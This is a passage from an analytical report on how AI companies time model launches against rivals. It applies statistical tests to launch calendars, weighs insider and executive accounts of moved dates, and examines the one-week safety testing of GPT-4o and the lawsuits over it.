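Other rules for choosing leading models give different gaps. Keenable also lists 27 models that took the lead on another benchmark index. The average gap between the five most recent leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026. With those gaps, the chance of another leader arriving within a day would have risen from 2% to 17%, then fallen to 10%. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks.

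A less strict rule could keep every model that came near the best of its day. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, launched the same day, scored 154.33. Meta's model was about half a year behind, since Epoch AI measures frontier progress at 14 points a year. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, launched on 5 August 2025, scored 140.69, almost seven points below the company's own best model at the time. Requiring both models to be near the top would keep 5 February 2026 and drop the other two dates.

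All of these rules are defensible, so whoever does the counting should choose one before seeing which pairs survive it, and must apply it to both the close launches and the baseline. Using different rules for the two can produce opposite conclusions, neither of which tells us anything about the companies. Comparing the few episodes that reporters noticed with the pace of the broad tracker would make it look as if companies avoid each other's dates. Comparing the same episodes with the pace of record-setting models would make it look as if the episodes can't be coincidences.

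### Errors of a single day

A same-day match disappears if one date is wrong by a day, and published lists often disagree by that much. Evertune's *AI Model Release Dashboard* dates Claude Opus 4.6 to 4 February 2026, a day before Epoch AI's date, and it also dates Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash one day earlier than Epoch AI does. This consistent difference looks like a time-zone error in the software. Such a shift doesn't affect matches within one list, because every date moves by the same amount, but anyone who took Anthropic's dates from one list and OpenAI's from the other would lose the match on 5 February.

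Releases from China raise the same difficulty. Borri and colleagues date both MiniMax's M2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 to 12 February 2026, while Epoch AI dates GLM-5 to 11 February. Morning in Beijing is the previous evening in California. DemandSphere, a marketing-data company, corrected six release dates in its own model tracker in a single audit in April 2026.

Some differences come from the choice of event. An Epoch AI table lists both the day a model was published and the day its tested version came out. For OpenAI's o3, those dates are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, so a list of announcements would place it next to different rivals than a list of launches would. Dates also vary by country. GovAI found that companies delayed or skipped 11% of their releases in the European Union. Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days after it reached American users, although software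 developers in both places got it at the same time.

Researchers can also merge close launches on purpose when they compile a list. Borri and colleagues measure share prices, so they need dates when the stock market is open. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on a Saturday in February 2026, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 two days later, on a US market holiday. The economists therefore assigned both to 17 February and counted them as a single event. This is sensible for a study of share prices, but anyone using the same calendar to study launch dates would find one event where there had been two launches.

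### Shifting a calendar by whole weeks

The formula assumes that launches fall at random and at a steady pace, but companies prefer certain weekdays, space out their own launches and have sped up over time. A better test uses the companies' real launch calendars and removes only the link between one company's calendar and another's. None of the lists above was made for such a test. Borri and colleagues tested share prices, SwiftAlerts looked for acceleration and GovAI looked for delays.

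The test compares how many times two companies launched on the same day with how many times they would have if every launch by one of them were moved by the same number of weeks. Shifts from 13 weeks earlier to 13 weeks later give 26 altered calendars. If the companies paid no attention to each other, the true calendar should have about as many same-day launches as a typical altered one. Moving by whole weeks keeps Tuesday launches on Tuesdays and preserves the gaps between a company's own launches. Stopping at 13 weeks keeps each launch in a period with a similar pace of launches.

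From 2023 to 13 August 2026, Epoch AI's list has 27 launch days for OpenAI, 20 for Anthropic and 26 for Google, counting a day once even if a company launched several models on it. OpenAI and Anthropic launched on the same day twice, on 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026, and never on adjacent days. OpenAI and Google launched on adjacent days twice, on 13–14 May 2024 and 16–17 April 2025, and never on the same day. Anthropic and Google never launched on the same day or on adjacent days.

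| Companies and type of match | True count | Average of 26 shifted calendars | Shifted calendars with at least the true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, same day | 2 | 1.1 | 7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, within one day | 2 | 1.6 | 11 |
| OpenAI and Google, within one day | 2 | 2.6 | 21 |

None of the counts in the table is clearly different from chance. OpenAI and Anthropic launched on the same day twice, compared with an average of 1.1 times in the shifted calendars, but about a quarter of those calendars have two or more same-day launches. Moving Anthropic's launches 12 weeks earlier produces four. OpenAI and Google had slightly fewer close launches than their shifted calendars did.

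The list leaves out the first Claude, which Anthropic launched on the same day as GPT-4 in March 2023. Adding it raises the true count to three, which five of the 26 shifted calendars equal or exceed. The list also stops before 22 September 2026, when the two companies again launched on the same day. Adding that date alone would bias the test, because it would include a match but leave out the companies' other autumn launches, which might not have matched. Errors of a few days in older entries could also change the shifted counts by one or two.

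The bigger limitation is that the test can miss much deliberate timing. Suppose Anthropic had placed two of its 20 launches on OpenAI's dates on purpose and left the rest to chance. The expected number of coincidences would be about three, and five shifted calendars reach three by chance. With so few launches, the test could detect only a company that timed a large share of them against one rival. Pooling more companies would help, but it would also raise the risk of false positives. Four companies make six pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level gives a 26% chance that at least one will look suspicious by accident.

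### Before and after a rival's launch

A count of matches doesn't show who went first. Another test compares how often a company launches in the week before a rival's launch and in the week after. A shared deadline, such as a holiday or the end of a financial quarter, should produce extra launches in both weeks. A company that reacts to its rival should have extra launches only in the week after, and one that tries to launch first should have them only in the week before.

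On the same list, Anthropic launched a model in the week before an OpenAI launch three times and never in the week after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three days before GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 a week before GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the average pace of the surrounding months, about three launches would be expected by chance in the weeks before OpenAI's launches and about three in the weeks after.

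The week before is therefore ordinary, but the week after would be empty by chance about 4% of the time. Anthropic may have avoided the days when OpenAI's new model was getting the most attention. But an empty week before OpenAI's launches would have been just as easy to explain, so the 4% figure makes the result look more surprising than it is. The contrast is also weaker over two weeks, with five launches before and three after, compared with an expected six on each side.

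Even a strong pattern wouldn't show which company was reacting to the other. If Anthropic often launched just before OpenAI, it could have learned OpenAI's date and launched first, or OpenAI could have had a model ready and released it in response. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, and the dates alone fit either explanation or coincidence.

### Launches on the eve of a conference

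Conferences make it clear which company could have timed its announcement around the other's. Google announces the date of I/O months ahead, so an OpenAI launch the day before can't have influenced that date. A researcher could list the conferences of all the major companies, including OpenAI's DevDay, and count the rival launches on the one or two days before each. They would then compare that count with the count for the same weekdays one or two months earlier and later, when the pace of launches was similar and no conference was near.

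Google held I/O only four times from 2023 to 2026, which makes it hard to rule out coincidence. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI launched a model the day before one of these conferences, when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's 27 launch days fall within a span of about 890 weekdays, so it launched on about 3% of them. The chance of at least one launch on four given weekdays is then about 12%.

That is low enough to be interesting but not enough to rule out coincidence, and the calculation is biased against coincidence. People ask about the eve of I/O because they remember GPT-4o, so the calculation uses the event that raised the question as evidence. A fair test would involve choosing the conferences and the number of days first, then counting only launches after that choice. With one or two conferences per company each year, a firm answer would take several years, unless companies launched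 before nearly every conference.

Rivals' launches can also fall near a conference for innocent reasons. Companies may avoid the last weeks of December and August, which would push both launches and conferences into the same months. Comparing conference weeks with nearby weeks removes most of this effect, but not all of it, because a rival may plan a May launch for the same reason that Google holds its conference in May.

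### Why a clear result would still leave two explanations

If a much longer list showed far more close launches than expected by chance, the companies would be choosing dates with each other in mind. But the list would not show whether a company had matched a rival's date by bringing a launch forward or by holding back a finished model. In the earlier example, the company that cut its tests short and the one that finished them and waited would both be listed under day 15, and every statistical test described here would count them identically.

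In principle, bringing launches forward should make the days after a rival's event unusually quiet, while holding models back should empty the days before it. Anthropic's lack of launches in the week after OpenAI's could mean that it brought launches forward to get in ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic could also have postponed those launches until the attention had moved on, which would have given its testers more time rather than less, or the gap could be chance.

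More data would reduce the role of chance but would not show which of the other two explanations is correct. A list of launches does not include the launch date each company had planned before it learned of its rival's move, which is needed to tell them apart. It also leaves out the date the tests ended, which is needed as well to find out whether any testing was lost.

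## What insiders and executives say about chosen dates

People inside an AI company can know which launch date it had planned and when its tests ended. Some have talked to reporters, usually anonymously, and a few executives have spoken publicly. They have said a fair amount about planned dates but very little about tests.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

Reuters reported on 11 June 2026, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg and The Indian Express as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, that OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. According to four people familiar with the matter, Sam Altman told staff to build one that could be ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

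Some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface. At one point officials had considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, 104 days after the chatbot's actual launch. That gap is an upper limit on how much Anthropic could have sped up the launch, because officials had only considered March and might have released Schulman's interface sooner for unrelated reasons.

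Nobody at OpenAI confirmed or denied this account on the record in the story. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond.

The rumour was true, but Anthropic was further from a launch than OpenAI seems to have feared. Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it held the model back to do safety research. It opened Claude to business customers on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. If Altman had waited, the two companies might have launched their chatbots together, although ChatGPT's success could have changed Anthropic's plans.

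The four people described an order to build something fast, and Reuters quoted none of them on safety tests. If staff finished the chatbot in those two weeks, testers had at most two weeks with the finished product. They could have had much longer with earlier versions of the chat interface and with the underlying model, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 rather than the newer GPT-4.

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis raised concerns that the company had rushed ChatGPT out without proper board oversight, according to Republic World's *Ex-OpenAI Tech Chief Warns of Collapse, Accuses Altman of Chaos*. Trial witnesses can face cross-examination, unlike anonymous sources, but Zilis had worked for Musk's companies and he was the plaintiff. Her complaint is also about who approved the launch, and staff may have completed the tests even if directors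 heard about the product too late to ask.

### Altman's remark about DeepSeek, January 2025

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1 and just after American technology shares fell, Altman responded in a post on X, reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases". He was saying publicly that OpenAI would bring some releases forward because of a rival's launch.

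Sam Altman also said that OpenAI was mostly excited to keep following its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. He didn't name a model or give any old or new launch dates.

BGR guessed that Altman meant the reasoning model o3, but the later launches don't support that. When OpenAI presented o3 and the smaller o3-mini on 20 December 2024, Altman said he expected to release o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, three days after his post but in line with the December schedule. It released o3 on 16 April, later than he had suggested. OpenAI may have brought forward products that had no public date, such as deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which it launched on 2 February, but nobody outside the company can measure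 by how much.

Altman also had good reason to make the remark whether or not he meant to act on it. Investors had just begun to doubt that American companies needed to spend so much on AI, and customers were wondering whether to switch to a cheaper model. A promise of faster releases addressed both concerns and was easy to make. The post is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted people to think it would respond to DeepSeek, but weaker evidence that it changed any launch date.

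### GPT-5.2 and the "code red" memo

The dispute over GPT-5.2 is more informative because reporters published the planned date before the launch and an executive then responded. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, and six days later Google released Gemini 3, which overshadowed it. On Monday 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) relayed The Information's account of the memo, in which Altman called this "a critical time for ChatGPT". He also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's own evaluations.

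OpenAI uses a code red to redirect people and computing power. Mint's *OpenAI's ‘code red’ response to Gemini-3 could arrive next week* described a scale of yellow, orange and red, with red the most urgent, and said that OpenAI had earlier declared a code orange for ChatGPT. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), a separate source said that Altman asked for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Later that month, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared a code red several times before. He described it as a way to make staff drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal.

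In the memo, Altman also postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Pressure from Google therefore delayed some of OpenAI's launches while reportedly bringing another forward, and a list of model launches would include only the one that came early.

Tom Warren of The Verge then reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 on 9 December. According to The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model in ‘code red’ response*, Warren reported that OpenAI had first scheduled the model for late December. His sources said that it was "ready to be released", according to a passage quoted in Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*. Warren also warned that development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements could shift the date, and OpenAI launched the model on 11 December. If "late December" means the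 18th to the 31st, the launch came one to three weeks earlier than first planned.

Mint, The Independent and Hall all took the planned date from Warren, so their articles don't independently confirm it. His prediction was nearly right, which suggests that his sources knew the schedule but doesn't show that they were right about the earlier schedule or why OpenAI changed it.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had been working on the model for many months and could not produce one in a week.

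Simo's statement and Warren's report can both be true. Altman promised the model for "next week" in the same memo that declared the code red, so OpenAI had probably chosen the week before the extra staff and computing power arrived. But Google had launched Gemini 3 thirteen days before the memo, and OpenAI could have moved the date in between. Kahn also paraphrased Simo as telling reporters not to see the model as a direct response to Gemini 3. She explained that the model took months to build, but OpenAI could have spent a year building GPT-5.2 and still moved its launch from 22 December to 11 December because of Google.

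OpenAI's executives also said that "alpha customers", who try a model before release, had been using GPT-5.2 for several weeks. These included Notion, Box, Shopify, Zoom and the legal AI company Harvey, any of which could have contradicted the claim. Kahn pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had completed the model before the code red. If "several" means at least three, the customers had it by 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 appeared. In that case, Google's launch could have influenced when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 but could hardly have changed the model itself.

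Early customers check whether a model does their own work well. Harvey would notice if the model misread a contract, but had no reason to check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can also keep training a model while customers use an earlier version. Customers' early access makes it likely that OpenAI had a nearly finished model several weeks before the launch, and so had time to run its safety tests, but it doesn't show when those tests ended.

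Simo also said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. That could be true even if the company had fitted the same protocols into fewer days. Her examples of improved safety were self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, which matter a great deal for a chatbot but are tested separately from dangerous abilities.

The Wall Street Journal reported in the week of the release that some OpenAI employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had gone ahead anyway. Engineers would probably have spent the extra weeks training and tuning the model, and each change could have forced safety testers to repeat work, so a delay might not have given the testers any more time with the final version. The request is still good evidence that people inside OpenAI felt hurried, and a team short of time to fix a model's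 weaknesses may also be short of time to find them.

### Fifteen minutes on 5 February 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to TechCrunch, both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

The order and the short gap are well supported. IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* also described Anthropic as launching first and OpenAI as following within the hour. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) noted that OpenAI's model appeared while Anthropic was still comparing Opus 4.6 with the older GPT-5.2. Neither article covers the original plan, for which TechCrunch appears to be the only source. Its reporters were in a position to know, because companies often brief journalists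 before a launch on the condition that they not publish until a set time. A reporter briefed by both companies would have seen that the two times matched and that one later changed.

The OODA Loop article instead said that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's. It also wrongly put the launch on a Wednesday, so its account of the timing deserves some caution. Both versions could be true, since OpenAI could have chosen Anthropic's hour and Anthropic could then have moved its launch. If the companies happened to choose the same day, there is also a good chance that they chose the same hour by coincidence, because American technology companies often announce products at 10 a.m. Pacific.

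If TechCrunch is right, Anthropic cared about appearing first in news feeds and on social media. Fifteen minutes could decide which model reporters wrote about first and which company's benchmark chart was already out of date when the other appeared. The move makes sense only as a bid for attention, since no customer would choose a supplier because it launched fifteen minutes earlier.

The move can't have affected testing, and Anthropic would have made it even if it had tested the model for a year. By the morning of a launch, a company has already decided that it has tested enough, finished its system card and put the model on its servers. Even if someone had still been running a test at 9:45, the change would have shortened a testing window of 20 eight-hour days by less than 0.2%.

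Nobody has explained the choice of day on the record, though it matters more than the choice of minute. One possible reason is the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February, when both companies were due to run television advertisements. Anthropic's mocked adverts in chatbots, which OpenAI had recently announced it would test. Even without a rival, each company had a reason to have a new model on sale before tens of millions of people saw its name. As with Lunar New Year, both could have planned their tests around the date.

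### Reasons given in advance, July and September 2026

The reasons given for two launch dates in July 2026 did not mention the rival company. According to an Axios source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic's Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*, OpenAI had been waiting for the US government, which approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after additional testing and meetings. OpenAI then said it would launch on Thursday 9 July. Musk said after that announcement that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would open Grok 4.5 to the public on the Wednesday, and he credited strong feedback from customers in the beta test.

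The feedback Musk cited may well have been strong, but it can't explain why the launch had to come the day before OpenAI's. He could have had the model ready already, in which case choosing Wednesday didn't shorten testing, or he could have ended the beta test early. His explanation is consistent with both, and a chief executive would be unlikely to admit cutting a test short.

The reporting on Anthropic in September is unusual because it described the motive before the launch. On 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that three sources had told Reuters the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic declined to comment. A week earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his call for slower development.

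The pressure came partly from prospective investors in Anthropic. Ramp found that Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending it tracked, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different models, spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some investors told Reuters that they were reconsidering Anthropic's lead in the business market. Others saw little threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers.

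Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 three days after the Reuters report. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presented OpenAI's same-day launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna as a response. Anthropic could have been responding to Astra, and OpenAI to Anthropic. But Reuters' sources did not name the model or give its original launch date, so the report doesn't show that Opus 5.5 launched early.

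One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic was still evaluating the safety of its next model as part of deciding whether to release it. If that model was Opus 5.5, the company was weighing safety results within days of its launch. That would be normal if managers were reviewing finished tests, but more worrying if the tests were still under way, and the source's remark doesn't make clear which it was. Anthropic was at least treating the launch as undecided during the evaluation. Besides safety and rivalry, it was also discussing whether new models would hurt its profits.

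### How much time each launch gained

The table ranks the cases by how much time the company reportedly gained. The last two have no planned date to compare with the actual one.

| Launch | Reported change | Time gained | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | from March 2023, which officials had considered, to 30 November 2022 | up to 104 days | four anonymous people, three and a half years later |
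| GPT-5.2, 2025 | from late December to 11 December | one to three weeks | The Verge's anonymous sources, days before the launch |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | from 10:00 to 9:45 | 15 minutes | TechCrunch, on the day |
| OpenAI's releases after R1, 2025 | not given | unknown | Altman, in public |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | not given | unknown | three anonymous people, days before the launch |

Only ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 were reportedly moved up by enough to take a meaningful amount of time from testing. The largest reported shift is also the least certain, because it is measured from a date that officials had considered, not one the company had scheduled. Losing one to three weeks would have been serious for GPT-5.2 if testers had needed all of that time, but early customers' access suggests that the model was nearly final well before the launch.

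These accounts still have some value despite being anonymous. Employees can lose their jobs for discussing unreleased products, so reporters would hear little from inside if they insisted on names, and Reuters had several sources for each of its stories. The harder problem is that people unhappy about a rushed launch have more reason to call a reporter than people who thought the schedule was reasonable. Sources may also know that a launch moved by two weeks without knowing how the change affected testing, or whether the safety team had already finished.

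The companies' own statements have the opposite bias. OpenAI has reason to promise earlier releases because it wants investors to see it as quick. Once a model is out, it has reason to deny that a rival affected the date because it also wants customers and governments to see it as careful. Suppose that, before hearing from Simo, someone thought it 70% likely that Gemini 3 had moved the date of GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI would certainly deny this if it were false and would deny it nine times out of ten if it were true. The denial then lowers the probability only to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.30), or about 68%, because OpenAI would probably have made it either way. The claim about early customers deserves more weight, because OpenAI would have risked embarrassment by inventing it.

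Hindsight affects accounts of ChatGPT's launch most. Nobody knew in November 2022 that the chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer application in history, but by 2026 the two-week order had become the start of a famous story. People who tell it now may give the Anthropic rumour more importance than it had at the time and forget duller reasons for launching. Executives at companies that launched later have also been presenting their own histories more favourably. Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months after ChatGPT did, because it still had many problems and people would not have accepted it from Google. Goldman quoted him without challenge, though this is a flattering explanation of why Google lost.

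The Verge's report on GPT-5.2 and Reuters' report on Anthropic avoid this problem because their sources spoke before anyone knew how the launches would go, so either report could have turned out wrong. The companies also reportedly competed in the same way over their plans to sell shares, which makes the stories about launches somewhat more plausible. According to Reuters, executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic pressed their financial advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks set up internal barriers to prevent leaks. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later.

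People close to the industry can see more of a pattern in launch dates than there is. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, the bet is that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. On Epoch AI's list, though, neither company followed the other more often than chance would predict. Angelopoulos may be remembering the launches that fit the pattern, and his company's rankings get more attention when people believe the leading companies are fierce rivals.

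## The GPT-4o launch the day before Google's conference

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its I/O conference. People inside OpenAI have said more about this model's testing than about that of any other launched in the period. OpenAI and its critics agree that staff ran the tests for catastrophic risks in one week. Families suing OpenAI over deaths and mental breakdowns allege that Sam Altman ordered staff to hurry so that OpenAI would beat Google, and that this harmed their relatives.

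### The calendar

Google published the date of I/O in mid-March 2024, two months ahead. OpenAI did not announce until Friday 10 May that it would stream an event the following Monday. About 30 minutes before OpenAI's stream began, Google posted a teaser video of an AI assistant describing what a phone's camera was showing.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red-teamers start work on early versions of GPT-4o |
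| Mid-March | Google announces I/O for 14 May |
| April | OpenAI's preparedness team and its leaders agree on a fallback plan |
| 10 May | OpenAI announces an event for 13 May |
| 13 May | Google posts its teaser; OpenAI presents and launches GPT-4o |
| 14 May | Google's conference opens |
| 12 July | The Washington Post reports on the week of tests |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

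The most striking part of OpenAI's event was a spoken conversation with the model, but customers got only text and image features that day. OpenAI kept testing the new voice mode and released it to a small group of paying users on 30 July, 11 weeks later. It could have handled the whole model the same way, showing it on 13 May and launching it in June, and would still have taken attention from Google. Launching the text version immediately had some extra value, because OpenAI also gave it to free ChatGPT users.

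On launch day OpenAI said that GPT-4o scored no higher than "medium" on any of the four catastrophic risks it tracked: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the model acting on its own. OpenAI published the system card 87 days later, and until then outsiders had very little with which to check that claim.

### One week of tests

Three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The protocol came from the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff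 to a launch party before the tests began.

The party is weak evidence, because any company that sets a launch date will book a room before the last test is done, and the employees expected the model to pass. The invitation does show that the leaders considered the 13 May launch date settled before they had test results.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, which is consistent with the later launch of voice. She also said the company would allow more time in future.

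A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing was "squeezed". In April he had seen that time would be short and had spoken to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, his team started dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could begin as soon as the model arrived. He added, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

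His account makes the week look less reckless, because staff had moved the preparation out of the testing window and paid for more people to work in parallel. The fallback plan also let OpenAI respond to a bad result by shipping a different version on the same date, but only if somebody recognised the result in time. By his account the testers finished, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the scores and advises the leaders, had been warned that it would have little time to analyse them.

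Testers had to wait for the final version of GPT-4o, so finishing training a day late would have shortened testing as much as launching a day early. Because the launch date was fixed, each extra day engineers spent improving the model left testers one day less. Rivalry may explain why the date could not slip, but it doesn't explain why the final model arrived only a week before launch.

The week of testing also covered only catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red-teamers who had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They looked for disallowed content, including self-harm, as well as misinformation and bias. Their work began about ten weeks before the launch and continued for six weeks after it, mainly because the voice features had not yet been released. One important set of tests on the near-final model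 therefore took a week, but OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o as a whole took longer.

The one-week duration of the testing is unusually well supported. Companies accused of rushing tests usually dispute the facts, but here someone defending the process gave the same duration as its critics. The two sides disagree about whether a week was enough. Testers could have completed every test on their list and still had no time to follow up an odd result, and neither side has published a record of what the testers left undone.

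### Whether Google was the reason

The Washington Post's sources said that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, but the article does not give Google's conference as the reason. The sources also did not say that OpenAI had planned to launch later in the year, that it had planned months of tests, or that Altman overruled anyone. Many readers who knew when the conference was made the connection themselves.

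In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the events, reported that OpenAI executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's conference to draw attention away from their larger rival. Safety staff had nine days to do more testing than the company had first planned, and worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their work. The newspaper also reported that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

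The published result was less alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates three of the four risks low and persuasion "borderline medium", and the framework at the time allowed a launch at medium. In OpenAI's tests of political persuasion, AI-written content was more persuasive than human-written content in three of 12 cases, but not overall. The two accounts may describe different stages of the analysis or reflect different understandings of the standard.

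Google's conference probably influenced OpenAI's launch date. The day before a rival's biggest event of the year is an odd choice for a company that wants the news to itself, and the Journal's sources said the conference was the motive. There is much less evidence that OpenAI moved the launch up from a far later date. It could have chosen mid-May as soon as Google announced I/O in March, or it could have been nearly ready and picked the best day within a two-week span. If it chose the date in March, it may have planned a short testing window from the start instead of shortening a longer one.

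### What the lawsuits add

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Edelson's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on their behalf, alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch up from "later that year" to 13 May. It also alleges that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* reported the same claim about the launch date from the original filing.

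The Raines' complaint sets out what they intend to prove. They make their claims about other people's conduct "upon information and belief", the standard legal phrase for things plaintiffs believe but did not witness. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove to a jury that the decision to rush had cost Adam his life.

Other plaintiffs have repeated the account. When two legal groups filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced that the suits "show" OpenAI compressing months of tests into a week to beat Gemini to market, though at that stage this was only an allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, makes the same claims, as does its *Complaint* for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. Carrier sued in June 2026, and her lawyers allege that Altman scrapped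 a plan to launch only after rigorous tests, "to steal the spotlight".

| Allegation | In The Washington Post's article? | Support the lawyers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Tests took one week | Yes, and a preparedness team member agreed | Press reports |
| Party invitations went out before tests began | Yes | An employee's words in the article |
| OpenAI had planned months of tests | No | "Reports"; a comparison with GPT-4 |
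| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Complaints by staff, yes; Altman's part, no | None |
| Altman moved the date from later in 2024 to beat Google | No | None |

The best-supported allegations all come from the newspaper, sometimes indirectly. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* summarised the newspaper's article under a headline about the safety team speeding through testing "in under one week". Carrier's lawyers use almost the same words, including "reportedly" and "under one week", whereas the original wording was "a single week".

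To support the claim about months, they point out that OpenAI spent over six months evaluating GPT-4. Testing time did fall sharply from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone had planned six months for GPT-4o, which was a much smaller step beyond the models OpenAI already sold. They also quote a tester who called the shorter testing "reckless", but the quotation comes from an April 2025 Financial Times article, published 11 months after the launch, and the tester was working on a later model, o3.

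The resignations that the lawyers cite also need careful reading. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the day after the launch, and Tech Justice Law said in a press release that the Raines expected to show he quit over it. But he had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he backed and then regretted the board's attempt to remove Altman. William Saunders, a research engineer who spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, had resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out. Jan Leike's resignation is better evidence. He co-led a safety team, left within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he was describing several years and did not mention the launch date.

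The lawsuits share lawyers and sources, so the story about Google is no more probable for appearing in twenty of them than in one. New evidence would have to come from OpenAI's files or sworn testimony.

### The cases in late 2026

In February 2026, California's courts grouped 12 suits over GPT-4o so that one judge in San Francisco can manage them before trial. Lawyers had asked for this in November 2025, and a court heard the request on 30 January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By June there were at least 18 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

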